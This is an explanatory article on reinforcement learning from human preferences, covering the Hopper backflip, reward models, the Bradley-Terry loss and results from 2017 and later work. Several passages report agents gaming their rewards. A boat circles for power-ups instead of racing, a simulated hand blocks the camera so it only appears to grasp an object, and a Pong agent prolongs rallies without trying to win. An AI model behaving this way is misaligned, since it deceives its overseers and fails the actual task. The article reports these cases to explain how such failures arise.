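# Teaching agents new goals through human judgement

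## What it means to teach a goal the environment does not contain

Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot used as a test case in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. The simulator gives points for moving forward without falling over, so a program trained on those points learns to hop. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted the robot to do backflips, for which the simulator has no points. They supplied the goal themselves by watching pairs of short videos of the robot, picking the one in each pair that came closer to a backflip, and training the program on a score computed from those choices. Any goal taught this way raises the questions of whether the program learned the goal the judges had in mind and whether its skill and its aim both persist when the situation changes.

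### The basic terms, in one robot

Gymnasium's *Hopper*, the documentation for a current version of the simulation, describes a flat figure with a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a foot. The *agent* is the program that makes the decisions. The *environment* is everything that responds to those decisions, here the simulated body, the floor and the physics. At each step the agent receives an observation, a list of 11 numbers that give the height of the torso, the angles of the body parts and their speeds. It sends back an action, three numbers that set the torque at the three hinges. A step covers 0.008 seconds, so the agent acts 125 times per simulated second. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action from an observation. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines a policy more strictly as a mapping from each state of the environment to a probability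 for every possible action. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes this mapping.

After each step the environment returns a *reward*. With the default settings Hopper's is

$$r_t = 1 + v_t - 0.001\,\lVert a_t\rVert^2$$

The 1 is for staying upright, $v_t$ is forward speed, and the last term is a small penalty on large torques. A score like this, which the environment supplies by itself, is the *built-in reward*. The agent tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of rewards over an episode, in which a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 usually makes later rewards count for less:

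$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the paper behind the backflip, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.995 for their simulated robots, so a reward 200 steps away counts a little over a third as much as an immediate one.

The Hopper environment doesn't reward backflips, and by default it also discourages them. The episode ends as soon as the torso tilts more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) from upright, while a full turn is more than 6 radians, so an agent that starts a backflip loses any reward it could still have earned. Christiano and colleagues removed such endings from their experiments because they had found that an ending gives the agent information about the task even when it cannot see the reward. An environment can therefore hold a goal in places other than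 its built-in reward, and anyone who wants to teach a different goal has to look for those too.

The situations that supply an agent's training data make up its *training distribution*. The policy and the physics together determine which situations the agent meets and how often, so this distribution shifts as the policy changes. For example, a robot in mid-backflip is upside down, a position that a competent hopper has no reason to be in. A situation is *out of distribution* if it is unlike those that supplied the training data or the human judgements. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives an example from medicine. Zech and colleagues found that a model for detecting pneumonia in chest scans had learned to recognise scans from hospitals with higher pneumonia rates, and it did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

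### Three meanings of "outside"

People who speak of an agent working "outside its training environment" can mean quite different things.

A goal the environment does not contain can be one that is missing from the built-in reward. The backflip is such a goal, a *novel objective*, although Hopper's body, the floor and the physics are unchanged. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback*, a post about the same work, states the aim: people should be able to specify a goal "even if it is not present in the environment". The researchers also taught a simulated runner to move forward on one leg. In Enduro, an Atari racing game that gives points for overtaking, they taught an agent to keep level with the other cars.

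A learned reward can score states that nobody has judged. The human choices train a *reward model*, a network that predicts how good a piece of behaviour is, and the agent trains on its predictions. According to DeepMind, people see only around 0.1% of what the agent does, so the reward model has to estimate the rest. DeepMind explains that if people stop judging early, the agent keeps exploring, the model overestimates the reward of some situation for which it has no feedback, and the agent learns to seek that situation out. In the table-tennis game Pong, this produced an agent that hit the ball back and forth indefinitely, without winning or losing the point.

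They can also mean that the finished agent is acting in a new place, such as another floor, another level of the game, or different scenery. Christiano and colleagues mention that the Enduro agent "gets confused by changes in background", which is a mild case because the changes occur within the game it trained on. They do not say whether the policy or the reward model was at fault, and either is possible because both networks take in the game's images.

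These failures are independent of each other. A hand-written formula for backflips sets a new objective but avoids the problem of unjudged states, because it returns a number for every state, though that number may be wrong. An agent that learned from ordinary game points and then plays an altered level is in a new situation, but no human judge was involved. A reward model might rank every conceivable backflip correctly while the policy trained on it slips on a smoother floor. Conversely, a policy can keep its balance on any floor while pursuing a goal the judges never intended. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation when the judges' feedback was correct throughout. The claim that an agent "generalised" is therefore ambiguous, because its skill may have carried over (policy generalisation), or its aim (goal generalisation), or both.

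### Why not write the reward by hand?

For the backflip, somebody did. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the announcement of the project, prints a reward function that took its developers two hours to write. In ordinary notation it is

$$r = \omega\,(1 + 0.3\,h + 0.1\,p + 0.05\,b)$$

where $\omega$ is the speed at which the torso rotates backwards, $h$ is its height, $p$ is roughly the power that the motors put into the joints, and $b$ is the speed at which the robot drifts backwards. It worked, although OpenAI found the result "a lot less elegant" than the flip that came from judgements. The formula multiplies together things that tend to accompany a backflip. No term in it refers to landing upright, which is surely part of what a person means by the word.

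This footnote is in tension with Christiano and colleagues' statement in the paper that it is unclear how to hand-engineer a reward for such behaviours. The comparison is also loose, because the paper's own authors judged the backflip and, more or less, judged elegance as well. The case against hand-written rewards is stronger for tasks further from simple physics. Christiano and colleagues give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where the reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is hard to see what function of them amounts to "clean". In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) attribute part of the difficulty to the user, who has only an implicit understanding of the task and so cannot write the specification down in any notation.

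*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) surveys more recent work in which language models design reward functions or give feedback in place of people. This saves labour, but the user still has to judge whether the resulting reward function captures what they wanted.

A formula that only approximates the goal can also lead to *reward hacking*, in which an agent scores highly on a reward while failing to do what its designer or judge wanted. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an example from a boat-racing game. In Rogero's summary, the boat speeds in circles collecting power-ups and never completes the race. Learned rewards can be hacked too, as the Pong agent shows, but a person who is still watching can give the odd behaviour a low rating, and the next version of the reward model will reflect it.

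### Why not demonstrate the task?

Demonstrations are another way to avoid writing a reward formula. An agent can copy them directly (imitation learning), or a program can infer a reward that would explain them and train an agent on it (inverse reinforcement learning). Both need somebody who can perform the task. No one can set three torques 125 times a second by hand, and Christiano and colleagues note more generally that it is difficult to demonstrate behaviour for robots with many joints and bodies unlike ours. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) adds tasks such as piloting a simulated helicopter, where a person would have to become an expert before giving a usable demonstration. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, had swarm robotics in mind, where the wanted behaviour belongs to the swarm as a whole and nobody knows what reward an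 individual robot should receive.

Even when a person can perform a task, their judgement may train an agent to do it better than they can. In *Deep TAMER* (2017), nine people each trained an agent to play the Atari game Bowling by giving it feedback while it played. Each person first played two games to set a baseline and practised giving feedback for 10 minutes. After 15 minutes of training, every agent matched or exceeded its own trainer's average score. Two games give only a rough measure of a person's skill, but the result was consistent across all nine trainers.

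A person who can neither write the reward nor perform the task may still be able to tell when it is done well. They can press a key for "good" or "bad", rank a new attempt against the best one so far, or choose the better of two short clips (a *preference comparison*). But they can reward only what they can see. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The developers had to add visual cues for depth.

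Scoring every step by hand would also take too long, since the backflip agent accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. A reward model makes the approach practical by turning less than an hour of human judgement into a reward for every step.

### From trainers' key presses to the 2017 collaboration

People had rewarded software by hand well before this. Knox and Stone review "clicker training" for robotic and simulated dogs, a method borrowed from animal trainers. They also describe Thomaz and Breazeal's agent, which worked in a virtual kitchen and added the trainer's signal to the environment's reward, so the combined reward still reflected the environment's goal.

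*TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) proposed a framework that ignores the built-in reward and is meant for trainers who know nothing about how the agent learns. The trainer watches the agent and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. A supervised learner fits a function $\hat{H}(s,a)$ that predicts the approval for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. The agent does not add up discounted future approval, since a trainer who marks an action as bad has presumably already considered its consequences.

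Human training had mixed results in Knox and Stone's 2009 experiments. In Tetris, agents with human trainers cleared about 66 lines per game by their third game, when most of the automatic methods had learned next to nothing. The best automatic method eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but only after thousands of games. Although a trainer could in principle teach any behaviour that the model could represent, Knox and Stone told the trainers to aim for the highest environmental reward. The experiments therefore show that a person can stand in for the built-in reward, but not whether a person can replace it with a different goal.

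Akrour and colleagues asked less of the human expert, who is "only able to judge and rank the behaviors" that the agent shows. They built on their scheme from a year earlier, in which the robot demonstrates a policy, the expert ranks it against the best so far, and the robot updates its model of the expert's preferences and picks a new policy to try. The model describes each demonstration by a vector $\mathbf{u}$, the share of time that the robot spent in each sensor-and-motor state. It scores the demonstration as a weighted sum $\langle \mathbf{w}, \mathbf{u}\rangle$, with weights that place preferred demonstrations above the others. After they improved how the robot chooses what to show next, a couple of dozen rankings were enough to produce a competent policy on two small test problems. They also noticed an early form of the problem with unjudged states. A state that no demonstration has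 reached has a weight of zero, so the learned score gives the robot no reason to go there.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their 2017 paper followed the same basic approach, and their main claim is that they scaled it up. The earlier problems had at most four degrees of freedom and relied on features that researchers had coded by hand. The new ones had dozens, or used raw Atari images. People now compared clips of one or two seconds instead of whole demonstrations, so they could make about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times as much time. The paper's first requirement was that the method should work for tasks where people can "only recognize the desired behavior". In Lambert's account, AI laboratories applied the technique to language models from 2019 onwards. The usual set-up there has no environment to move through, and the episode ends once the model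 has completed a prompt from a dataset.

Most of the experiments in the 2017 paper used goals that the environment already contained. The researchers hid the built-in reward from the agent, trained the agent on human judgements, and then used the hidden reward to check what it had learned. The backflip had no built-in reward, so Christiano and colleagues could check the result only by having a person watch it, and they published the videos.

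## Turning human judgements into a reward model

Teaching the agent to do a backflip took 900 comparisons. Each comparison recorded only which of two clips a person preferred, but the agent needs a reward at every simulated step. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict the person's choices from the rewards it assigned to each step.

### From a choice to a probability

The judge watches two clips and presses one of four keys: left is better, right is better, tie, or can't tell. The contractors who judged the standard tasks had a short description of each task and one general rule, to pick the clip "in which better things happen". They took 3 to 5 seconds per pair on average.

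A clip $\sigma$ is a list of observations and actions. Each answer goes into a dataset $D$ as a triple $(\sigma^1, \sigma^2, \mu)$, where $\mu$ splits one vote between the clips. If the person picks the first clip, $\mu(1)=1$ and $\mu(2)=0$. A tie gives each clip half a vote, and the program discards pairs marked "can't tell".

The reward model $\hat r$ takes the observation and action from one step and returns one number. For the simulated robots it was a small network with two layers of 64 units. For Atari it was an image network that took in four consecutive frames. Adding up the outputs over a clip gives the clip a predicted total, and the two totals give the probability that a person will choose the first clip:

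$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)+\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^2_t,a^2_t)}$$

Here $o_t$ and $a_t$ are the observation and action at step $t$, the superscripts label the clips, the hats mark estimates, and $\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2$ means the person prefers the first clip to the second. The exponential turns any total, including a negative one, into a positive number, so the fraction lies between 0 and 1. With $R_1$ and $R_2$ as the two totals, the formula simplifies to $1/(1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)})$, which depends only on their difference. This is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Chess ratings work similarly, because the difference between two players' Elo points predicts how often one will beat the other.

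Training looks for the network weights that make the recorded answers most probable. It does so by minimising the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\sum_{D}\big[\,\mu(1)\ln \hat p+\mu(2)\ln(1-\hat p)\,\big]$$

The sum runs over every answer in $D$. For each one, $\hat p$ is the model's probability that the person picks the first clip, so $1-\hat p$ is its probability for the second. When the person made a clear choice, one of the two terms is zero, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice. The loss is close to zero if the model confidently predicted the choice and large if it confidently predicted the other option.

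The formula adds up rewards without discounting, so it assumes that a good half-second at the start of a clip counts as much to the person judging as one at the end. It also assumes that people judge only what the clip shows. The contractors were told to do this, but people may also weigh where a clip seems to be heading. Because each clip gets a single total, the formula implies that preferences are consistent. If people usually prefer clip A to B and B to C, they should also prefer A to C. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, cite psychological research in which people's preferences break this rule.

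### One comparison worked through

Suppose the model predicts a total of 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second. The chance that the person prefers the first is

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2+e^1} = \frac{7.389}{7.389+2.718} = 0.731$$

Christiano and colleagues also assumed that 10% of answers are random. A random answer picks each clip half the time, so the prediction becomes $0.9 \times 0.731 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.708$.

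If the person picks the first clip, the loss for this pair is $-\ln 0.708 = 0.345$. A wider gap would reduce the loss, so training slightly raises the predicted rewards in the first clip and lowers those in the second, which moves the next prediction for the pair somewhat above 70.8%. If the person picks the second clip instead, the loss is $-\ln 0.292 = 1.231$. Training then narrows the gap, with a push about 2.4 times as strong because the model had given this choice a lower probability.

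A tie also narrows the gap between the two totals. Its loss is the average of the two losses, here 0.788, and is lowest when the totals are equal. Ties are therefore worth keeping as evidence that two clips are about equally good. In Atari games where points are rare, a simulated judge often declared a tie because neither clip contained any points, and these ties were still informative as long as there were not too many. The program did not count "can't tell" as a tie. In the pendulum task, that answer often meant that the pendulum had moved off the screen, and counting it as a tie would have taught the model that an invisible pendulum was as good as whatever the other clip contained.

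A single comparison doesn't show which steps made a person prefer one clip to the other. Training adjusts the predicted reward for every step in the clip, including those that didn't affect the judgement. The model can learn which steps matter only because similar steps appear in many clips. If a robot lying on the floor appears mostly in clips that people rejected, assigning low rewards to lying on the floor reduces the training loss across the whole dataset.

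### Wrong answers

The 10% allowance accounts for people pressing the wrong key at a roughly constant rate, however obvious the right answer is. Under the plain formula, a gap of 6 between the totals gives the worse clip a 0.25% chance of winning. A slip on that pair would produce a loss of 6.0 and push the model hard in the wrong direction. With the allowance, predicted probabilities stay between 5% and 95%, the loss for one answer never exceeds 3.0, and the same slip pushes the model only about 4% as hard. The drawback is that when the model is confidently wrong, the allowance also weakens the effect of a correct answer.

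Real error rates may well be higher. Rajaram and colleagues cite estimates between 5% and 38%, and a 25% rate of disagreement among labellers. The disagreement rate is not an error rate, because two people who each make independent mistakes 15% of the time will disagree on about a quarter of the pairs, and some disagreements are differences of taste.

The researchers tested the effect of errors by taking datasets of 100 to 500 comparisons, flipping a share of the answers at random, and training agents on the resulting rewards. One of the methods they tested was the Preference Transformer, a Bradley-Terry reward model built on a larger network. On one Hopper dataset, its agents' average score fell from 90 with the original answers to 79, 68 and 53 with 10%, 20% and 40% flipped. On a dataset for Walker2d, a two-legged robot, the score stayed near 110 with up to 20% flipped and dropped to 94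 at 40%. The Hopper scores varied a lot between training runs, with standard deviations of 25 to 36 points, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. Random flips are also only a rough approximation of human error, since people presumably make most of their mistakes when the two options are close.

Their own method, SARA, encodes all the preferred clips together as one vector instead of comparing clips in pairs, and rewards the agent for behaviour that resembles that vector. A few mislabelled clips therefore have little influence. SARA scored 5.5 points higher than the Preference Transformer on average over 24 combinations of task and error rate, but scored lower in 8 of them. Rajaram and colleagues recommend it for unreliable labels and accept that Bradley-Terry models do well when the labels are good.

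### Ensembles, normalisation and held-out data

Hopper's reward model has roughly 5,000 adjustable weights, far more than the 900 comparisons used to teach the backflip can determine. Many different settings of the weights would fit the answers about equally well but give different rewards elsewhere. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained an *ensemble*, usually of three networks. Each network's dataset is drawn at random from the original comparisons, with replacement, until it is the same size as the original. Some comparisons appear two or three times in a dataset and others not at all, so the networks learn somewhat different rewards. Averaging their rewards reduces the effect of any one network's errors, and their disagreement gives a rough measure of uncertainty, which also helps to choose the next clips to show.

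The program normalises each network's output before averaging so that the network with the largest numbers doesn't dominate. It also normalises the agent's rewards, because comparisons don't determine where zero is. Adding 5 to the reward for every step raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so no predicted choice changes. The size of the rewards is not very meaningful either. If a judge never contradicts themselves, the model can keep lowering its loss by widening the gaps between the clips' total rewards, even when the judge finds the clips almost equally good. Christiano and colleagues shifted the average reward to zero and set the standard deviation to 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. The Atari value let them keep the training settings they used with the real game scores.

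Moving the zero point would have been risky if episodes could still end early, because an agent that gets a positive reward at every step gains by prolonging the episode, while one that gets a negative reward gains by ending it quickly. The 2017 experiments had no early endings, so the problem didn't arise.

The program also holds out a fraction $1/e$ (about 37%) of the comparisons as a validation set for each network, which is about the share that drawing with replacement leaves out anyway. Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, discourages the network from memorising individual clips. The program adjusts this penalty to keep the validation loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. A higher ratio suggests memorising, and a lower one suggests that the penalty is keeping the network from learning as much as it could. But the validation clips come from the same pool of behaviour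 as the training clips, so a low loss on them isn't evidence that the rewards are right for behaviour that appears in neither set.

### Comparisons against scores, clips against frames

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found that people compared clips far more consistently than they scored them, especially in the robot tasks and the novel tasks. They also ran a test with simulated judges, which removed human inconsistency as a factor. In this test, one reward model learned from comparisons, and another learned to predict each clip's true total reward by minimising the squared error.

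In robot control, with 700 simulated labels, comparisons worked much better, probably because true totals vary enormously in size. A model trained to match them mostly fits the extreme values, while a model trained on comparisons only has to get the order and the rough gaps right. In Atari, with 5,500 simulated labels, neither method won consistently. The researchers had clipped the game rewards there, so the model in effect only had to predict their sign, which removed the problem of widely varying sizes. Clipping doesn't suit robot control, where the agent has to learn how much better one movement is than another.

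Christiano and colleagues compared clips with single frames in the robot tasks only. Single frames would have needed significantly more comparisons to give the same result, since a frame of an upside-down robot could come from a good backflip or a bad fall. Longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame, so the best length depended on how long people took to judge each clip. With very short clips, people needed a while to understand the situation, and beyond a certain length their time grew in proportion to the clip. The researchers aimed for the shortest length in that proportional range, which was 1.5 seconds for the robots and 1.7 seconds for Atari. That may still be too short for some games. In Q\*bert, the agent trained by human judges never got past the first level, and the researchers suspect that the short clips were confusing.

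### Ratings, demonstrations, corrections and descriptions

A preference comparison gives at most one bit of information, so other kinds of judgement might give more per answer. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compared six kinds of judgement in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, using ten environments that included Hopper and five other simulated robots. All the judges were programs with access to the true reward or to expert agents trained on it. Each kind of judgement had 10,000 examples per environment.

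| Type of judgement | What the simulated judge supplied | What the reward model learned to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10, based on the clip's true return | The score |
| Comparison | The clip with the higher true return | The choice |
| Demonstration | A clip of an expert agent | That the expert beats random behaviour |
| Correction | An expert's clip from the same starting state | That it beats the original clip |
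| Description | The average true reward of a cluster of similar states and actions | That average |
| Descriptive preference | The better of two such clusters | The choice |

Four of the types use the Bradley-Terry loss, while ratings and descriptions use squared error. Demonstrations fit the Bradley-Terry form more naturally than they might seem to. In maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Yu and colleagues describe, the probability that an expert produces a behaviour $\tau$ is

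$$p(\tau) = \frac{\exp R(\tau)}{Z}$$

where $R(\tau)$ is its total reward. This has the same shape as the formula for two clips, except that the denominator $Z$ covers everything the agent could have done instead. In a continuous environment $Z$ can only be estimated by sampling. Metz and colleagues avoided the problem by setting each demonstration against one stretch of random behaviour.

Agents trained with descriptions or descriptive preferences generally performed best. Demonstrations did best in Swimmer, and in most environments at least one other type of feedback matched or beat ordinary comparisons. When Metz and colleagues added errors to the feedback, the rewards learned from descriptions stayed closer to the true reward than those learned from ratings or comparisons. With fewer examples, ratings and descriptions did noticeably worse, while comparisons were relatively unaffected.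 Averaging the reward models for all six types of feedback matched the best single type in HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, but was no better than the average type in Walker2d.

Descriptions succeeded in large part because of how the simulation defined them. Each was the true reward averaged over a small neighbourhood of states and actions, not words, and the model had 10,000 of them. A person couldn't supply anything like that, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting real descriptions would be difficult.

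The good results for ratings can probably be reconciled with the 2017 finding on robot control. A scale from 1 to 10 limits how far apart two scores can be, which probably removes much of the trouble that raw totals caused, and 10,000 ratings is a lot more than 700. No person rated anything, so the experiment also doesn't test whether people compare more consistently than they score.

Metz and colleagues point out that their reward models are well defined only for the kinds of behaviour in the datasets. Behaviour that looks very different from the data is out of distribution, even if it is better than the experts'. They didn't expect agents to surpass the experts easily, and for the most part the agents didn't.

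### Reasons and free text

People can also explain their choices. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected 350 human comparisons of routes that a simulated off-road robot drove to a goal. People also tagged the route they preferred with reasons such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". One network learned to predict both the choice and the tags, which was meant to make its internal features reflect what the person cared about. Some of the models were also penalised for rewards that were large or that jumped from one step to the next, because comparisons only loosely determine the reward for each step.

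The learned reward was added to the built-in one, so the task was not a new objective. With the learned reward at the higher of two weights, robots trained on choices alone reached the goal without a collision in 65.0% of runs, about the same as the 67.5% for the built-in reward by itself. Adding reasons raised the figure to 68.3%, adding the penalty instead raised it to 81.7%, and adding both gave 73.3%. At the lower weight, the combination did best, with 78.3% against 66.7% for choices alone. Three annotators who didn't know which policy they were watching also favoured the robots trained with reasons over those trained on choices alone, but they liked those trained with the penalty at least as much. The penalty, a simple constraint on the step rewards, therefore helped about as much as reasons or more, and it required nothing more from the judges.

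Free text lets the judge say more. In *From Words To Rewards* (2026), Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi had 26 people comment on an agent that was supposed to follow a hidden path through a grid. A language model received each comment, the agent's route and the positions of landmarks such as a clock. It returned a list of squares, each labelled good or bad, and these labels trained the reward model directly, without a Bradley-Terry step.

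At first, many comments were of little use. One participant wrote "follow the gray path until you reach the star", but neither was visible to the language model. The researchers then gave people brief instructions to refer to steps and landmarks and to avoid comparing attempts. With four comments per run from instructed people, 25.5% of runs produced an agent that followed the path exactly. No run did so with comments from uninstructed people or with four preference comparisons. With true labels for every square the agent visited, the figure was 25.0%.

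This test favours language feedback because it counts interactions rather than time, and typing a comment takes longer than pressing a key. Four comparisons are also very few for a method that normally uses hundreds. The same applies to the test on Reacher, a simulated arm that has to touch a target, where Martín-Urcelay and colleagues allowed ten comments or ten comparisons. Christiano and colleagues used 700 comparisons for their version of that task.

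A written comment lets a person judge a situation before it occurs, which more comparisons of the same clips wouldn't allow. For example, "Go above the clock" assigns a reward to a square that the agent may never have entered. After a single comment, the instructed runs reduced their error by 42%, more than the runs that received true labels only for visited squares. However, the reward model depends on how the language model interprets the comment, and about three in ten labels were wrong even with instructions.

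## Training behaviour on the learned reward

Once a reward model can score every step, training an agent on it is ordinary reinforcement learning, except that the reward keeps changing because people keep judging new clips during training. Christiano and colleagues built their 2017 method around this changing reward. They used the method to teach goals that the environments already rewarded, then three that had no built-in reward.

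### The loop: act, ask, refit

The agent starts with a random policy. The program cuts its behaviour into clips and collects a first batch of comparisons, a quarter of the total for the robots and 500 for Atari. Three processes then run in parallel:

1. Act: the agent moves through the environment, and the reward model scores each step. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the sum of the scores.
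2. Ask: the program draws pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, ten times as many as it will show to anyone. Each network in the ensemble predicts which clip a person would choose, and the person sees the pairs on which the predictions vary most.
3. Refit: the reward model trains on the answers collected so far, using the cross-entropy loss, and its new weights go back to the acting process.

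These processes run asynchronously, so if people answer slowly, the agent keeps training with the current reward model. In Atari, the reward model typically trained on one comparison for every ten steps the agent took.

In the backflip example, the first clips would mostly show a robot falling over, but a person can still prefer a fall with some backward rotation to one without. The reward model then gives higher scores to backward rotation, the agent rotates more, and later pairs contain half-flips and bad landings to choose between. Nobody has to describe a backflip. But each round of answers covers only what the agent can do so far, so people have to keep comparing new clips.

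### Learning from a reward that moves

Many reinforcement learning methods are *off-policy*, meaning they can learn from experience collected by older versions of the policy. They store past steps in a replay buffer, along with the reward each step earned, and reuse them many times. This is efficient when the reward is fixed, but when the reward model changes, the agent keeps learning from stored rewards that the current model would no longer give.

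Christiano and colleagues therefore preferred policy-gradient methods, which had already worked with changing rewards in other research. They used advantage actor-critic (A2C) for Atari and trust region policy optimization (TRPO) for the robots. Both are *on-policy*, meaning the agent collects experience with its current policy, uses it for an update and then discards it. TRPO relies on a limit on how far a single update can move the policy to keep the agent exploring. That limit may not be enough when the reward changes, since the agent can settle into a habit before the reward model has learned what people want. To address this, the researchers adjusted the entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping the choice of action partly random, which was the only setting of the learning algorithms they tuned.

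The timing of the questions matters too. If people answered everything at the start, the reward model would know only clumsy early behaviour. If they answered mostly at the end, the agent would spend much of its training on a poor reward. For the robots, the rate of questions after $T$ steps was proportional to

$$\frac{2\times10^6}{T+2\times10^6}$$

so it fell to half the initial rate after 2 million steps and to a quarter after 6 million. Atari followed a similar schedule with 5 million in place of 2 million. The Atari reward model also trained on only the latest 3,000 answers, so that new answers about new behaviour had enough weight. In a run with 5,500 comparisons, the first 2,500 had dropped out by the end.

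Human contractors worked at uneven rates, so they couldn't follow the schedule exactly. Christiano and colleagues give this as one possible reason why training on human answers worked somewhat worse than training on simulated ones in Atari, because a burst of answers covers a narrow range of situations.

### Keeping the task out of the environment

To test what an agent can learn from human judgements alone, the researchers had to remove other hints about the task, including early episode endings. With a positive learned reward, Hopper could learn to stay upright just from those endings, even if no one had ever compared standing with falling.

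In the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues replaced episode endings with a penalty in the hidden reward for leaving the permitted range, and the agent had to learn about that penalty from the comparisons. In Atari, the game still restarted after the last life, but the agent received no signal when it lost a life or a game ended, so it experienced one continuous episode. The simulated judges counted a penalty in place of each ending, except in Pong.

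The researchers also covered the score in all the Atari games, because a reward model that sees the screen could learn to read it. They blanked out the count of enemy ships in the shooting game BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro. For the robots, they dropped the built-in penalty on large torques because a person watching a video can't see torque, so human judgements couldn't have taught the penalty.

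### The benchmark results of 2017

Each of the eight robot tasks used 700 human comparisons. The resulting agents nearly matched agents trained on the real reward, although their training was less stable. With 1,400 answers from a simulated judge, agents did slightly better than with the real reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it also gave credit for behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward.

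Human answers ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful, depending on the task, except on Ant, a four-legged robot, where people did clearly better than the simulated judge. This was partly because the instructions told them to prefer a robot that stood upright, which was useful guidance for a learner that couldn't yet walk. The human results come from a single run per task, while the others are averaged over five runs, and one of the authors judged two of the eight tasks.

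Agents were trained on seven Atari games with 5,500 human comparisons per game, and the results were mixed. In BeamRider and Pong, agents trained on 3,300 simulated answers matched or nearly matched those trained on the real score. In Space Invaders and Breakout, agents trained on simulated answers improved a lot but never did as well as those trained on the real score. Training on human answers generally worked about as well as training on 40% fewer simulated answers.

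Enduro was the clearest success. An agent that drives at random almost never overtakes, so it rarely scores, and the standard method, A3C, learned little when trained on the real score. Human judges tended to favour any progress towards passing a car. The agent trained on their judgements beat the A3C agent, but only matched published results for DQN, an older method that also used the real score. DeepMind describes this result as superhuman.

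Q\*bert was the clearest failure, since the agent with human judges never beat the first level. With simulated judges, the agent eventually performed almost as well as one trained the ordinary way. The network could evidently represent the reward, so the problem was either the human answers or the clips people had to judge. DeepMind's post says that the method didn't work "at all" on Breakout, but the paper reports scores of 20 there with simulated judges, or 50 with enough labels.

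The accounts also differ on how much of the agent's behaviour people saw. The conference version of the paper and its 2023 revision both give "less than 1%", while DeepMind's post gives "around 0.1%". Rough calculations from the published settings for two kinds of run are closer to the paper's figure. For the backflip, 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips make 45 minutes of video out of about 70 hours of experience, or about 1%. For an Atari game, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips make 275,000 steps out of 50 million, or 0.55%. DeepMind's lower figure may come from the paper's broader estimate that a separate reward model reduces the need for human interaction by about three orders of magnitude.

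### Three goals without a built-in reward

For the novel objectives, the researchers kept the settings from the benchmark tasks. Two simulated robots learned new behaviours, each in less than an hour. After 900 comparisons, Hopper could consistently do a backflip, land upright and do another, and after 800, Half-Cheetah moved forward on one leg. In Enduro, the agent trained for 4 million frames with roughly 1,300 comparisons and learned to stay almost exactly level with other moving cars for "a substantial fraction of the episode".

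Reusing the settings is good evidence that the method wasn't tailored to these goals, and a backflip is different enough from hopping that no agent would learn it by accident while maximising forward speed. But the evidence of how well the agents learned is limited. The authors supplied all the feedback themselves, knowing how the reward model worked and able to guess which answers would help it. The contractors who gave feedback on most of the benchmark tasks knew neither the environments nor the algorithm. The paper provides videos, but no failure rate, number of attempts or ratings from anyone outside the team.

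The Enduro goal is also looser than it sounds. The human judges were told in writing that having no cars around was fine too, so an agent could meet the goal by keeping level with traffic or by avoiding it. Only the videos show which it did.

All three agents performed in the environments where they had trained, so the results don't show whether the backflip would still work on a different floor. They also don't show whether the Enduro agent had learned to keep level with cars or only with the pixel patterns cars make against a particular background.

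### The endless rally

Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time, using simulated judges. Choosing pairs at random instead of by disagreement did better in some tasks, so the rule for selecting questions wasn't essential. Asking all the questions at the start of training hurt performance much more.

In Pong, agents trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless rallies. An untrained player misses nearly every ball, so the early clips presumably showed many lost points and very few wins. A reward model can learn from those clips that missing the ball is bad, but it has little chance to learn that getting the ball past the opponent is good. An agent that maximises this partial reward can therefore do very well by keeping the rally going indefinitely.

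None of the simulated judge's answers was wrong. The reward model failed because the answers all concerned situations a beginner encounters, and the agent encountered different ones as it became competent. This is compatible with DeepMind's explanation, since a model trained on few long exchanges can miss the value of winning a point and also overrate keeping the ball in play.

Continued judging corrects this. Once the agent starts to rally, rallies appear in the clips. A person who sees one next to a winning shot will pick the winning shot, and the next reward model will score winning shots higher. Christiano and colleagues conclude that people generally have to keep giving feedback as the agent learns. Collecting more comparisons early on would be a poor substitute, because the agent can't yet do what the missing clips would show.

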